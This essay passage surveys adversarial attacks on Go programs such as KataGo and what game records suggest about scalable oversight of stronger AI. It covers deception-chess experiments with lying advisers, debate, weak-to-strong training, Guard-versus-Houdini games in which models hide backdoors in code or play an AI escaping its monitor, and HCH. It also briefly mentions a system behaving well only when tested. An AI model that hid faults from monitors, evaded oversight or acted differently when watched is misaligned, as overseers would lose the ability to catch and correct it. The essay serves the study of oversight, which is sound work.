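Pelrine could also beat the defended programs. He needed more than 20 attempts to make one of the new attacks work against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Another, which uses a larger ring, worked on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. The transformer was the easiest for him to beat.

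In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong summary of this research, Wu explains why learning some rings doesn't protect KataGo against others. Rings differ in size, in whether they enclose secure space, in how many liberties each neighbouring group has, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play covers enough combinations in ordinary fights for the network to learn general rules, but it almost never produces rings. Each adversary finds one or two of the gaps in what KataGo has learned, then stops searching because it is already winning.

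Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives up two stones in a sequence that depends on recapturing one. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so a group KataGo had counted as captured survives. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more. Pelrine managed it only against KataGo without search.

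The May 2024 network was the newest that they tested. KataGo has kept training since then and now supports transformers, so its latest networks may be harder to attack. But the transformer result gives little reason to expect that changing the network will be enough to stop the attacks. In other games, finding weak spots is starting to take less effort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an adversary first.

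People can also beat KataGo without using a weak spot if they start far enough ahead. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top Korean player, won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin began with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours plus 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns. In the second game, Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. Like the games against Leela with missing pieces, the match shows roughly how large a handicap the best human needs, but it isn't evidence that KataGo's weak spots are still there.

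### Average strength and worst-case reliability

An ordinary rating measures a program's average strength, which is its expected score against the opponents it usually meets. Worst-case reliability is its expected score against the opponent that does best against it, out of all those someone could realistically find or train. In 2022, KataGo's expected score was close to 100% against people who played normally, but its worst-case score was at most 3% at 4,096 visits.

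The two can differ this much because a rare mistake hardly affects the average. If a ring arose in one ordinary game in 1,000 and KataGo always lost that game, its rating against an equal opponent would fall by less than one Elo point. The true rate was probably lower. In comments on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that rings had appeared in far less than a few tenths of a percent of training games, too rarely for the network to learn a general way to judge them. An opponent who knows how to produce a ring can bring one about in almost every game.

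Making a program stronger on average doesn't necessarily remove its weak spots, and repairing them may reduce its average strength only slightly. After its nine rounds of defence, KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker at 4,096 visits than before. It was still far stronger than any person, but it hadn't become reliable.

Tseng and colleagues propose a test of reliability that compares the program with an ordinary skilled person. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over from the program during a game. The program fails if the person would then consistently and deliberately get a much better result without hindsight. None of the Go programs they tested passes, because an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. In a real game, without the observer, the amateur would have to recognize when to take over and also leave KataGo alone for the hundreds of moves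 on which it plays better.

### What the search needs

The KataGo attack had three advantages, and other searches had only some of them. The researchers could run as many games as their computing budget allowed, and the adversary played more than a million. KataGo didn't change while the adversary was learning to beat it. Each game also ended with a clear win or loss, so the adversary could be trained on what had worked.

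The five professionals who played AlphaGo as a team in 2017 had only one game. Even if AlphaGo had the same blind spot for rings, they had almost no chance of finding it while also trying to play well.

In April 2019, OpenAI gave the public much more access to OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had just beaten the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI wanted to know whether people could exploit it. Players had repeatedly beaten OpenAI's earlier one-against-one bot with unusual tactics, such as luring the computer-controlled soldiers off their normal path.

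The matches against OpenAI Five were open for 78 hours. Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). One team won ten of those 42, and only a few others won three in a row. GamesBeat reports that 115 people played on teams that beat Five and that 63% of them held the game's highest rank.

Ten wins by one team look more like a method than luck, but the team may also have been unusually strong. If there was a method, it didn't spread before the matches closed. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* reports that OpenAI concluded nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. That seems right for those three days, but it doesn't show that Five had no such weakness, because the public had little time to look. All the games, including those in which people played alongside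 Five, added up to 10.7 years of play, about as much as Five generated every 12 minutes in training.

People had found one reliable way to beat Five a year earlier, but it required changing the conditions of the game. In a 2018 exhibition, Five won the first two games against a human team. OpenAI then let the audience choose Five's characters for the third game, and the audience deliberately chose a bad lineup. The human team won. As with the hand-built Go position, an opponent couldn't normally force such a lineup on the program.

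The poker program Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, made the search for weak spots harder by changing its strategy during the match. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days, in a two-player form of poker that allows bets of any size. The professionals compared notes every evening and looked for bets that it handled badly. Libratus had worked out its basic strategy for only some bet sizes and treated any other bet as a similar one from that set, which gave the professionals a weakness to try to exploit.

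But each night, Libratus's software picked out the bet sizes that the professionals had used often that day and that were furthest from those in its plan, then computed proper responses to the most important ones. One of the professionals, Jimmy Chou, said that whenever they found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Libratus finished about $1.77 million ahead in chips.

The result doesn't show how much the nightly repairs mattered, since Libratus might have won without them. It also made fresh calculations during each hand instead of relying only on its basic strategy. Exploits were harder for the professionals to judge than they are for Go players, because luck decides most individual poker hands. Even a good exploit may lose money for a day, and a useless one may seem to work.

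An opponent that changes every night would also have made the KataGo attack harder. Each new adversary took hundreds or thousands of days of computing time on a single graphics processor, while defending against a known attack took much less. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while its attackers are still learning. However, attackers can sometimes practise in private on a similar program that stays the same. Pelrine could learn from games against one program and use the method on another.

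Stockfish meets all three conditions. Anyone can download it, each release stays the same, and the result of a game is clear. Yet no well-known method lets an amateur beat it from the normal starting position. That may be because it searches far more positions than a Go program does, and a mistake like the one with ring-shaped groups would have to go undetected in all of them. The possibility of a draw probably protects it too. In Go, misjudging one group can turn a winning position into a loss, while a chess engine that misjudges a fortress usually gives up only half a point.

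## Whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger player

Someone who can't beat Stockfish may still be able to tell whether one of its moves is good, so supervising looks easier than playing. The stronger player proposes moves, and the supervisor only has to decide which to accept, as Althöfer did in 3-Hirn when two programs disagreed. But Althöfer's programs were both designed to win. A supervisor may have an adviser whose mistakes are too deep to see, or one that deliberately recommends losing moves.

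### Four tasks of different difficulty

Supervising a player can involve finding the best move, recognising it when someone else suggests it, checking a forced line, or noticing that a move is bad despite a convincing argument for it. Finding the best move is the same task as playing, but the other three can be much easier, depending on the position.

Forced lines are the easiest for a weaker judge to check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) includes a Lichess puzzle rated 695 in which Black's queen captures a protected rook and gives check. White can only take the queen or block with the white queen, and Black mates on the next move either way. A beginner might never think of giving up the queen, but can confirm within a minute that it works. The adviser's strength doesn't matter, because the beginner can check both replies.

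Quiet moves can be hard for a weaker judge to check. In a position from *AI debate* (Willis, 2023), White can push the pawn on the edge of the board by one square or two. An engine rates the short push at +2 and the long one at −2. Neither push captures anything or gives check, so Black has dozens of sensible replies to both. Black can refute the long push with a pawn capture, but one reader who later studied the position with Stockfish still couldn't see why Black was winning, even after six more moves by each side.

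A judge can recognise a best move that wins by force just by checking the line. A quiet best move is harder to recognise because the judge has to compare it with the alternatives, as a player would, though a list of two or three candidates still helps a judge who would have overlooked the right one.

To notice a bad move, a judge working alone has to find the opponent's strong reply, which takes the same skill as playing. If somebody else points out the reply, the judge only has to check a line of play. Debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, relies on this, because each debater has a reason to expose the flaw in the other's proposal. We should therefore expect debate to work well when the flaw is short and concrete, and much less well for Willis's two pawn moves.

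### Three advisers, two of them lying

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested an experiment in which three experts, two of them lying, advise a chess player, to see whether the player improves. A LessWrong member who writes as Zane organised two such games.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US federation's scale, and the three advisers were rated 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly, while the other two, aphyer and Adam Yedidia, tried to make Alex lose. The opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com bot that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Alex and the advisers discussed the moves in a group chat and used about two and a half of the three hours they had for the whole game.

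Alex won. A player 400 points weaker than the opponent should score about 9% by the Elo formula, so the win is some evidence that the advice helped, but not strong evidence, because Komodo gave away pawns for nothing and played worse than the liars had expected. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but the game ended first.

Alex hadn't worked out who was lying, though he put 70% on aphyer being the honest one. He judged the moves instead of the advisers. He took agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and he avoided moves that looked risky. He recognised many of the suggested moves as good although he wouldn't have considered them himself, and he found choosing among them much easier than thinking of a move.

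On move 21, Zane recommended an active queen move. Aphyer thought it was clearly best, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped. The lie had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game and made him trust Aphyer more. On move 30, Zane suggested a pawn push that led to a simple winning endgame, but everyone was too suspicious of it to agree.

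This seems likely to happen whenever the adviser is much stronger than the judge. The adviser is most useful when it recommends a move the judge would have rejected, but the judge can't tell such a move from sabotage. Honest advisers can avoid suspicion by recommending only moves that look natural, but then they lose much of the benefit of their extra strength.

Liars have a similar difficulty. Adam kept recommending a king move that everybody else thought was terrible. He felt unable to drop it because disagreement from two probable liars wouldn't change an honest adviser's mind.

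In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess. His advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com and his opponent was a weaker bot, Komodo 10. The time limit was again three hours. On move 22, one of the liars urged Max to capture a rook with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, because it left Max's queen where White could take it. Max was worried about the clock and captured the rook immediately. He was checkmated twelve moves later.

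Trading queens first would still have won the rook, and a club player could easily have checked that two-move line. Max was still getting used to chess notation, and his advisers found they could discuss little beyond the next move or two. They argued instead from general principles, which a dishonest adviser can cite as easily as an honest one. The larger skill gap left Max unable to check short, concrete lines, the one task a weak judge does reliably.

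After the game, Max said he was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture was lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named the other one with 90% confidence. Max still lost, whereas Alex won without being able to identify the liars. Suspecting an adviser doesn't help much on a particular move if the judge can't tell whether the advice is bad.

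Zane never organised a third game. One win and one loss, with different players, advisers and opponents, are very little evidence of how often this kind of advice helps, and neither player played comparison games without it. If advice raised a player's score from 9% to 30%, the organisers would need about 50 games with advice and 50 without to be fairly sure of detecting the improvement.

### Questioning the advisers

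A few weeks later, Willis tried a version that took less work, using single positions instead of whole games. He wrote the arguments for both advisers himself and posted them for readers to judge.

In the position with the two pawn pushes, readers could ask the advisers anything they liked. One reader questioned both at length, prepared traps, and pretended to have rejected both recommendations to see how they would react. The reader then trusted the liar, with 75% confidence, and chose the losing push.

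The traps all concerned one black reply, a knight move. The reader never asked about the pawn capture that refutes the push because they believed the liar's claim that it didn't work. Willis thought that asking the honest adviser about either of the liar's two weakest claims would have revealed the disagreement. Before learning the answer, the reader guessed that more time would raise their confidence to about 85%, but it would have helped only if they had used some of it to ask the right question.

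In the other debate, readers saw a fixed exchange of arguments and couldn't ask questions. At least three of them preferred the weaker move, including one who was rated 2100 by the US federation and was, by Willis's own account, a better player than Willis. Two of the three judged for themselves that the weaker move, a queen trade, was good. The third had leaned towards the stronger move but switched after coming to distrust the adviser who recommended it. The two moves were close in strength, so this was a hard test. Still, it shows that using several judges may add little, since these three would have voted unanimously for the weaker move.

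This third reader said that they couldn't spot hidden traps once a line went three or more moves deep, and that beyond that depth they had to choose whichever adviser was more persuasive. They had also spent most of their effort checking the adviser who spoke first and were too tired to check the other as closely. They ended up distrusting only the first adviser, who was honest.

Willis is not a superhuman player or a practised liar, so better debaters might have made either side more convincing. A judge with enough time could also have the two advisers play out their lines on a board until one side was clearly winning. That would make chess easier to supervise than work with no final result to check.

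### Training a stronger player on a weaker one's answers

Advice is only one way to use a weak judge. Developers also train AI systems on people's judgments, and a stronger system might learn what its supervisor wants without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 with language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, using three kinds of task, including chess puzzles.

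They trained a small model on 50,000 puzzles with the correct first moves. This model then answered another 50,000, and they trained a larger model on its answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Every model then faced 5,000 new puzzles. The measure of success was

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

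If the supervisor solved 30% of puzzles, the student 40% and the ceiling model 70%, the student would have recovered a quarter of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied its supervisor's answers exactly would recover none of it.

There was some reason to expect the large model to do more than imitate its supervisor. The models had already been trained on many games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the large one had chess knowledge that its supervisor lacked. It might learn from even faulty answers that the task was to find the best move.

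The student could recover more than 40% of the gap when its supervisor was close to it in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. For any supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without any puzzle training.

Results differed on the other two kinds of task. On a range of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, larger students recovered more of the gap, often over half. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Results therefore don't carry over directly between chess and other kinds of work.

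In chess, Burns and colleagues had the weakest model train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, which then trained the largest. They used 50,000 new puzzles for each step. When the weakest model trained the student directly, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but it kept rising when they used intermediate models.

They also tried supervision that was correct but covered only easy material. Models trained on puzzles rated 800 or lower improved on the test overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than models with no puzzle training. A supervisor who can grade only simple positions may thus make a system more reliable only in those positions.

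In one way, these experiments understate how well supervision can work, because the weak model had to find the best move by itself, without a short list to choose from or a line to check. The models are also long out of date, and even the largest was a language model that had learned chess from written games and was much weaker than an engine. The percentages are less informative than the overall pattern, which is that in chess, a weak supervisor's answers became less useful as the gap between it and the stronger student grew.

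### A rating for supervisors

If judging and playing are different skills, they should be rated separately. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games between a Guard, which tries to supervise, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every model played both roles and received an Elo rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning follows the usual Elo formula, applied to the difference between its Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating.

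They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected the relationship to have three parts. Below some level g₁, a model can't do the task at all, and small improvements don't help. Above a higher level g₂, it already does the task as well as possible. In between, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

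rating in the game = E₁ + α × (g − g₁), for g between g₁ and g₂

Here g is general ability, E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau, and α is the number of points gained in the game for each point of general ability.

The researchers tested this on a version of Nim, a game with a known solution. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player can force a win by leaving the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16, because whatever the opponent adds next, the player can add enough to bring the two moves to a total of 5. The researchers explained the rules to various models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and had the programs play one another. The weakest models' programs were all about equally bad. Among stronger models, the programs' ratings rose with the models' general ability until the models found the winning strategy, then levelled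 off.

Some supervision tasks in chess have a performance ceiling that people can reach, unlike playing against an engine. For example, anyone who knows the rules can confirm a mate in two as well as a grandmaster can.

Four other games were closer to real supervision. In Mafia, a group of players tries to vote out the one among them who is secretly eliminating the others. In Debate, a judge reads a three-round argument between two models and has to pick the side that is telling the truth. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program, which must still pass its original tests but fail on an input the Houdini chooses. The Guard has to notice that something is wrong. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates what happens.

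From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | Who gains more as models improve | Guard's calculated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guards | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% is close to no supervision. In the other games, a random Guard would almost never win. A chess player who is 400 points behind scores about 9%, nearly the same as the Guards in Backdoor Code and Wargames. The scales differ, but these results are not evidence that supervising is much easier than competing.

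The table shows a more encouraging trend. In three of the four games, making both sides more capable by the same amount favours the Guard. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis got better only at writing faults that worked, not at hiding them. The Guards caught working faults about as often as before.

These results all depend on models that were playing a role only because a prompt told them to. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a human programmer, and a model that describes an escape to a narrator may be unable to carry one out. The percentages are best read as estimates for these particular games.

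### Chains of supervisors

A person could also supervise a slightly stronger system, use that system to supervise a stronger one, and continue until the chain reaches the system they care about. Burns and colleagues used intermediate models in a small example of this. Engels and colleagues worked out when such a chain should help.

Every link in the chain has to work, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the links' chances. Adding links makes each step smaller and therefore safer, but adds more chances to fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether supervising is easier than evading supervision when both sides are equally capable.

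Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and so wins 91% of the time. Suppose also that the final system is 800 points ahead of the first supervisor, and that both skills rise one for one with general ability. If the first supervisor oversees the final system directly, the Guard's advantage makes up only half of the difference, and oversight succeeds 9% of the time. Intermediate systems can divide the gap into equal steps, with each system supervising the next, but every step must then succeed. With two steps, each succeeds 50% of the time and the whole chain 25%. With four, each succeeds 76% of the time and the chain 33%. With eight, the chain's success rate falls to 27%, because the better odds at each step no longer make up for the added steps.

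If supervising has no such advantage, chains don't help. Supervising across a gap of 800 points in one step succeeds 1% of the time, and doing it in two steps of 400 succeeds 0.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues proved that, when both skills rise one for one with general ability, a single step is best if the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability or if the game heavily favours the Houdini. In the three games where Guards gain more from general ability, the best number of steps grew with the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best beyond it.

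The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps, and they fall further as the gap grows. The calculation also assumes the steps are independent, but a flaw that one supervisor passes on to the next could affect the whole chain.

Supervision usually has to succeed many times, just as a player has to get through every critical move. If each round succeeds 99% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of no failures drops to a half after 69 rounds.

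### When checking makes judges more confident

The judges in most of these experiments knew that someone was trying to deceive them. People who supervise AI at work more often have a system that is usually right, so they are tempted to accept whatever it produces. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people in that position, who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

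In one study, 192 people answered questions with help from an early version of GPT-4. The researchers chose questions that the model got right 75% of the time and that participants were unlikely to know the answer to. Everyone could talk to the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, to make them consider that it might be wrong.

Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but gave them no advantage overall. This is possible because most of the model's answers were right. Suppose the model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the arguments lead judges to correct an extra 12% of the 250 wrong answers and reject an extra 4% of the 750 right ones. The judges then gain 30 correct answers and lose 30, so their overall accuracy stays the same.

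In the other study, participants could check the model's long answers by searching online, and half of them also had the model's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance made no overall difference. Much like the reader who questioned Willis's two advisers, these judges didn't get better at spotting errors with the extra time and effort, despite feeling surer.

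Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of fact, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The longer conversations didn't necessarily mislead them, since people may have kept talking mainly when a question was hard. But much of their success with the model could come from simply answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

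That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't. It resembles a freestyle player's strategy of overruling the engine only in a fortress, and both become less useful as the machine improves. People who use it also don't really judge the model's reasoning. A supervision method should therefore have to do better than simply accepting the model's answers, and neither method that Recchia and colleagues tested did so reliably.

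A single persuasive adviser can make a judge less accurate. In work by Khan and colleagues that Recchia and colleagues describe, a model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time by design. Judges agreed with stronger models more often, so the judges' accuracy fell as the models improved. Zane's and Willis's players, by contrast, had advisers who disagreed, and they could use the disagreement to see where to look.

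## From games to the supervision of narrowly superhuman AI

Developers train many AI systems by having people rate their answers, then making the highly rated kinds more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once the system knows more than they do, they may reward answers that only look good. Scalable oversight aims to keep supervision reliable as systems improve, without human effort growing at the same pace. Results from chess and Go are relevant because they indicate how much more time, more people and machine help can narrow a gap in skill.

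### Practising on a system that is better at one task

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise supervising "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models already better than some group of people at one kind of task. One example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose training text included a great deal about illnesses. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it was trained to imitate internet text, so it tended to answer like a random internet user. Researchers would have to get the best advice it could give, and tell whether they had succeeded, while having less medical information to draw on than the model did.

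The closest precedent was a 2020 project at OpenAI, led by Paul Christiano, that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using people's ratings. Its summaries were better than the ones the posts' authors had written. But the raters could still judge the summaries, so the project didn't test the hard case of supervising a model whose work people can't judge.

Cotra suggested testing methods for the hard case by "sandwiching", which needs a model that is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Experts first train the model with their own demonstrations and ratings. Then non-experts try to train it to the same standard, with any help that doesn't draw on the experts' knowledge. For example, people who know only English and have a dictionary might supervise a model that translates into French. They could divide the work among many people, or have other models explain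 unfamiliar terms. Researchers then compare the result with the experts' version to see how close the non-experts came.

Cotra's proposal left out programs like AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only from games against itself. It plays moves that top players may not recognise as good, but its training signal came from the result of each game, not from human judgments. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, where no program can compute the score. Game records are therefore better evidence about how well weaker players can judge than about what training on their judgments would produce.

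Sandwiching also needs experts who know more than the model. For models that surpass everyone, Cotra suggested giving experts and laypeople the same help and comparing the models they train. If the help works, it should no longer matter which group started out knowing more. On a task such as picking shares, researchers could also wait a year and see which shares went up. The second check is more convincing, because two groups that use the same tools might make the same mistake.

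### Many short thoughts instead of one long one

Dividing the work among many people is the form of help most like a crowd match. In 2016 Christiano described an extreme version, an imaginary arrangement called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). A person named Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates him. The imitated Hugh has the same machine and can pass parts of the question to further copies, who can do the same. Hugh and his copies each think only briefly, but together they can do any amount of thinking.

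Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives an example in which each worker has 15 minutes. The first has to multiply 351 by 5,019, and asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, which they work out to be 1,505,700 and 250,950. The first worker then asks someone else to add these and one more 5,019, and returns the total of 1,761,669. If each worker above the bottom level asked ten others a question, a tree with four levels would take 1,111 people and about 278 hours of work.

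Nobody could hire that many people for every question, so an AI system would have to learn to imitate the whole tree. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano used AlphaGo Zero's training as a model for how it might learn. The program predicts which move it will eventually choose and which player will win. Its training then repeats three steps:

1. The program runs 1,600 steps of search, guided by both predictions, and finds a better move than its first guess.
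2. It trains the first prediction to match the move that the search chose, and the second to match the winner of the game.
3. The better predictions guide the next search, which finds better moves again.

Christiano's version replaces the search with breaking a question into parts. An AI assistant answers the parts separately, and the combined answer is better than the one it would have given immediately. The assistant is then trained to give the better answer directly, so it can handle harder questions in the next round. Christiano hoped that an assistant whose aims were close to right at the start would keep them, because it would improve by thinking longer rather than by maximizing a score.

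A commenter pointed out that a game of Go always ends with a winner, even if both players move at random. AlphaGo Zero can correct its predictions against that result, but HCH has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. Even this grounding has limits, since KataGo learned in much the same way and still misjudged ring-shaped groups, which self-play almost never produced.

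### The lawyer and the business owner

A commenter on Cotra's post argued that people had faced the sandwiching problem for centuries without solving it. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. An owner who is also an expert in contracts usually gets a much better one than the two produce together. The commenter had seen the same thing at work, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer and an engineer working together.

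One reply was that the owner could catch up by studying the relevant law for a year. A year is too long to spend on one contract, but an AI system might be able to simulate the extra thinking. The commenter objected that Christiano's method simulates more people rather than more time for one person. The other side agreed, but thought that a team of 2^100 copies of the owner might still draft a contract as well as an expert.

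A supporter of the idea gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One person with unlimited time could rate every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities for safety, price and dozens of other features. Alternatively, many copies of that person could each rate one feature of one neighbourhood, while other copies combined the ratings and compared the neighbourhoods in pairs. The commenter answered that this assumes problems can be divided, and called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders accepted that nobody knew whether the approach would work, but said the team only has to be as capable as an expert, not equivalent to one person thinking for a long time.

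Reviewing a contract seems harder to divide into parts than choosing a house. After a year of study, the owner would notice a dangerous clause without looking for it. In HCH, what one worker learns reaches another only if somebody asks the right question, and an owner who has never heard of a risk may not ask about it. Extra copies of the owner would have the same gap, just as copies of one Go program share its biases. But the copies could read law books and compile a list of questions to ask about every contract, so the gap may not be permanent.

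Another difficulty, Ought warns, is that a worker's wrong answer can pass up the tree and spoil the final one. If each of the 1,111 workers independently has a 1% chance of making a mistake, the chance that nobody makes one is about 1 in 70,000. Giving every question to three workers and taking the majority answer raises the chance that every answer is right to about 72%, but voting doesn't remove mistakes that the workers share.

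### Dividing up a chess position

Chess players can divide a position by moves or by features, and the two methods fail in different ways.

An engine divides the problem by moves. To confirm a mate in three, a group needs only one good move for White at each turn but has to check every reply by Black. If Black has 30 replies at each of two turns, there are 900 lines, and 900 beginners could check one each in a few minutes. None of them would need to understand the idea behind the mate. A mate in five could require checking 810,000 lines, although checks and other forcing moves usually leave Black far fewer replies.

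In a quiet position, analysts have to stop before the game is decided, so each can only give an opinion. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and each goes to a different analyst whose rating has a typical error of half a pawn. The top-rated move will look about 0.77 pawns better than it is, because choosing the highest rating favors overestimates. One person who judged all ten would apply the same standards to each, so some of the errors would cancel.

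Dividing by features takes less work, but it can miss how the features depend on one another. For example, Black's queen might protect a rook and also guard against mate on the back row. One worker is asked whether the rook is defended, another whether the back row is, and both correctly say yes. Black is still losing, because White can take the rook and the queen can't recapture without allowing mate. A club player who looked at the whole board would probably see the problem in seconds. Ought describes this general type of failure, in which every step looks fine locally but no one sees the whole problem.

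Ought suggests letting workers inspect the record of the whole tree, but concedes that reasoning about a large tree in small parts may be as hard as the original problem. In chess, the group could ask in every position whether any piece has two duties. That would catch the overworked queen, but someone would first have to know to ask it.

Long plans depend even more on one person seeing the whole position. Once Edwards wrote down his four-step plan against Osipov, other people could have examined each step separately, including how many moves it would take. It is much less clear how workers with 15 minutes each would have come up with the plan, since its early moves made sense only as part of the whole.

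Krush's analysis tree resembles HCH more closely than anything else in the game records, but it also had an editor who followed the whole game for months. Its success supports dividing the analysis under someone who knows how the parts fit together, which is a weaker claim than the one HCH depends on. A direct test could give 100 players 15 minutes each, show them only their own sub-questions, and compare their move with that of one equally strong player who had 25 hours. No well-known chess experiment has run this test.

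### How real supervision differs from a game

The game records make supervision look easier than it is in one respect, because a game ends with a result that nobody disputes. Bad health advice may take years to do harm, and a badly drafted contract may never end up in court.

The rules of a game are also fixed, so a player knows every move the opponent could make. An AI system with access to a company's computers may do something that its supervisors never considered. But fixed rules also restrict the human player, who can't require Stockfish to play only moves that a club player can follow. A supervisor can limit what an AI system is allowed to do, or reject work that comes without a checkable explanation. Supervisors who use this freedom may do better than we would expect from the games.

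People can trust a game engine without understanding its moves because games are easy to repeat. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes a similar point by asking whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. If a system completes 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. Supervisors can collect such a record for everyday work, but not for a decision that comes up once. Such a record is also weak evidence of how the system will perform on tasks chosen to make it fail, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

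An engine tries to beat its opponent, while most AI systems are supposed to help, and usually do. A supervisor mostly has to catch honest mistakes, which should be easier than beating an engine. The worst case is harder, though. Everyone knows what Stockfish is trying to do, but a system might behave well during training only because it has learned that it is being tested. Cotra admitted that practising on current models might not solve this problem, but hoped that researchers would at least see milder forms of it first.

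Because of the draw margin in chess, a player can make several small errors without losing. Some other tasks also leave room for error, and a summary can be useful even if it isn't the best possible one. But a single hidden fault in a program can let an attacker in. Results from chess are therefore too optimistic for tasks where one mistake is fatal, and Go, which normally has no draws, may be a better guide.

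Correspondence players can take days over a move, but supervisors can take that long only if the work can wait. A week's delay may be too long when an AI agent is changing a live computer system. A mathematical proof can wait because it doesn't become more dangerous while people read it, but reviewers may still fall behind. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes the morning after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need almost 14 years to read them all.

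### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can supervise a system that is far ahead of them by having a computer check its proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, with a Lean proof.

The hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The input is a list of conditions, each of which refers to three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out if some assignment satisfies all of them. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm takes time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables. Leaving aside a much smaller factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

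time = 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive c, the exponent is below cn once n is large enough.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) appeared two days after the announcement. Fortnow hadn't checked the proof, but wrote that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis had been refuted. By then, Anthropic had released its own paper, and two researchers had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI arranged for three leading complexity theorists to study the result, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis.

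Other experts have accepted results in the same way. Henry Yuen left a problem in quantum computing open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct because there is a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it. Quanta Magazine reports that a Lean check also gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result, a proof about fluid flow that 10,000 AI agents found.

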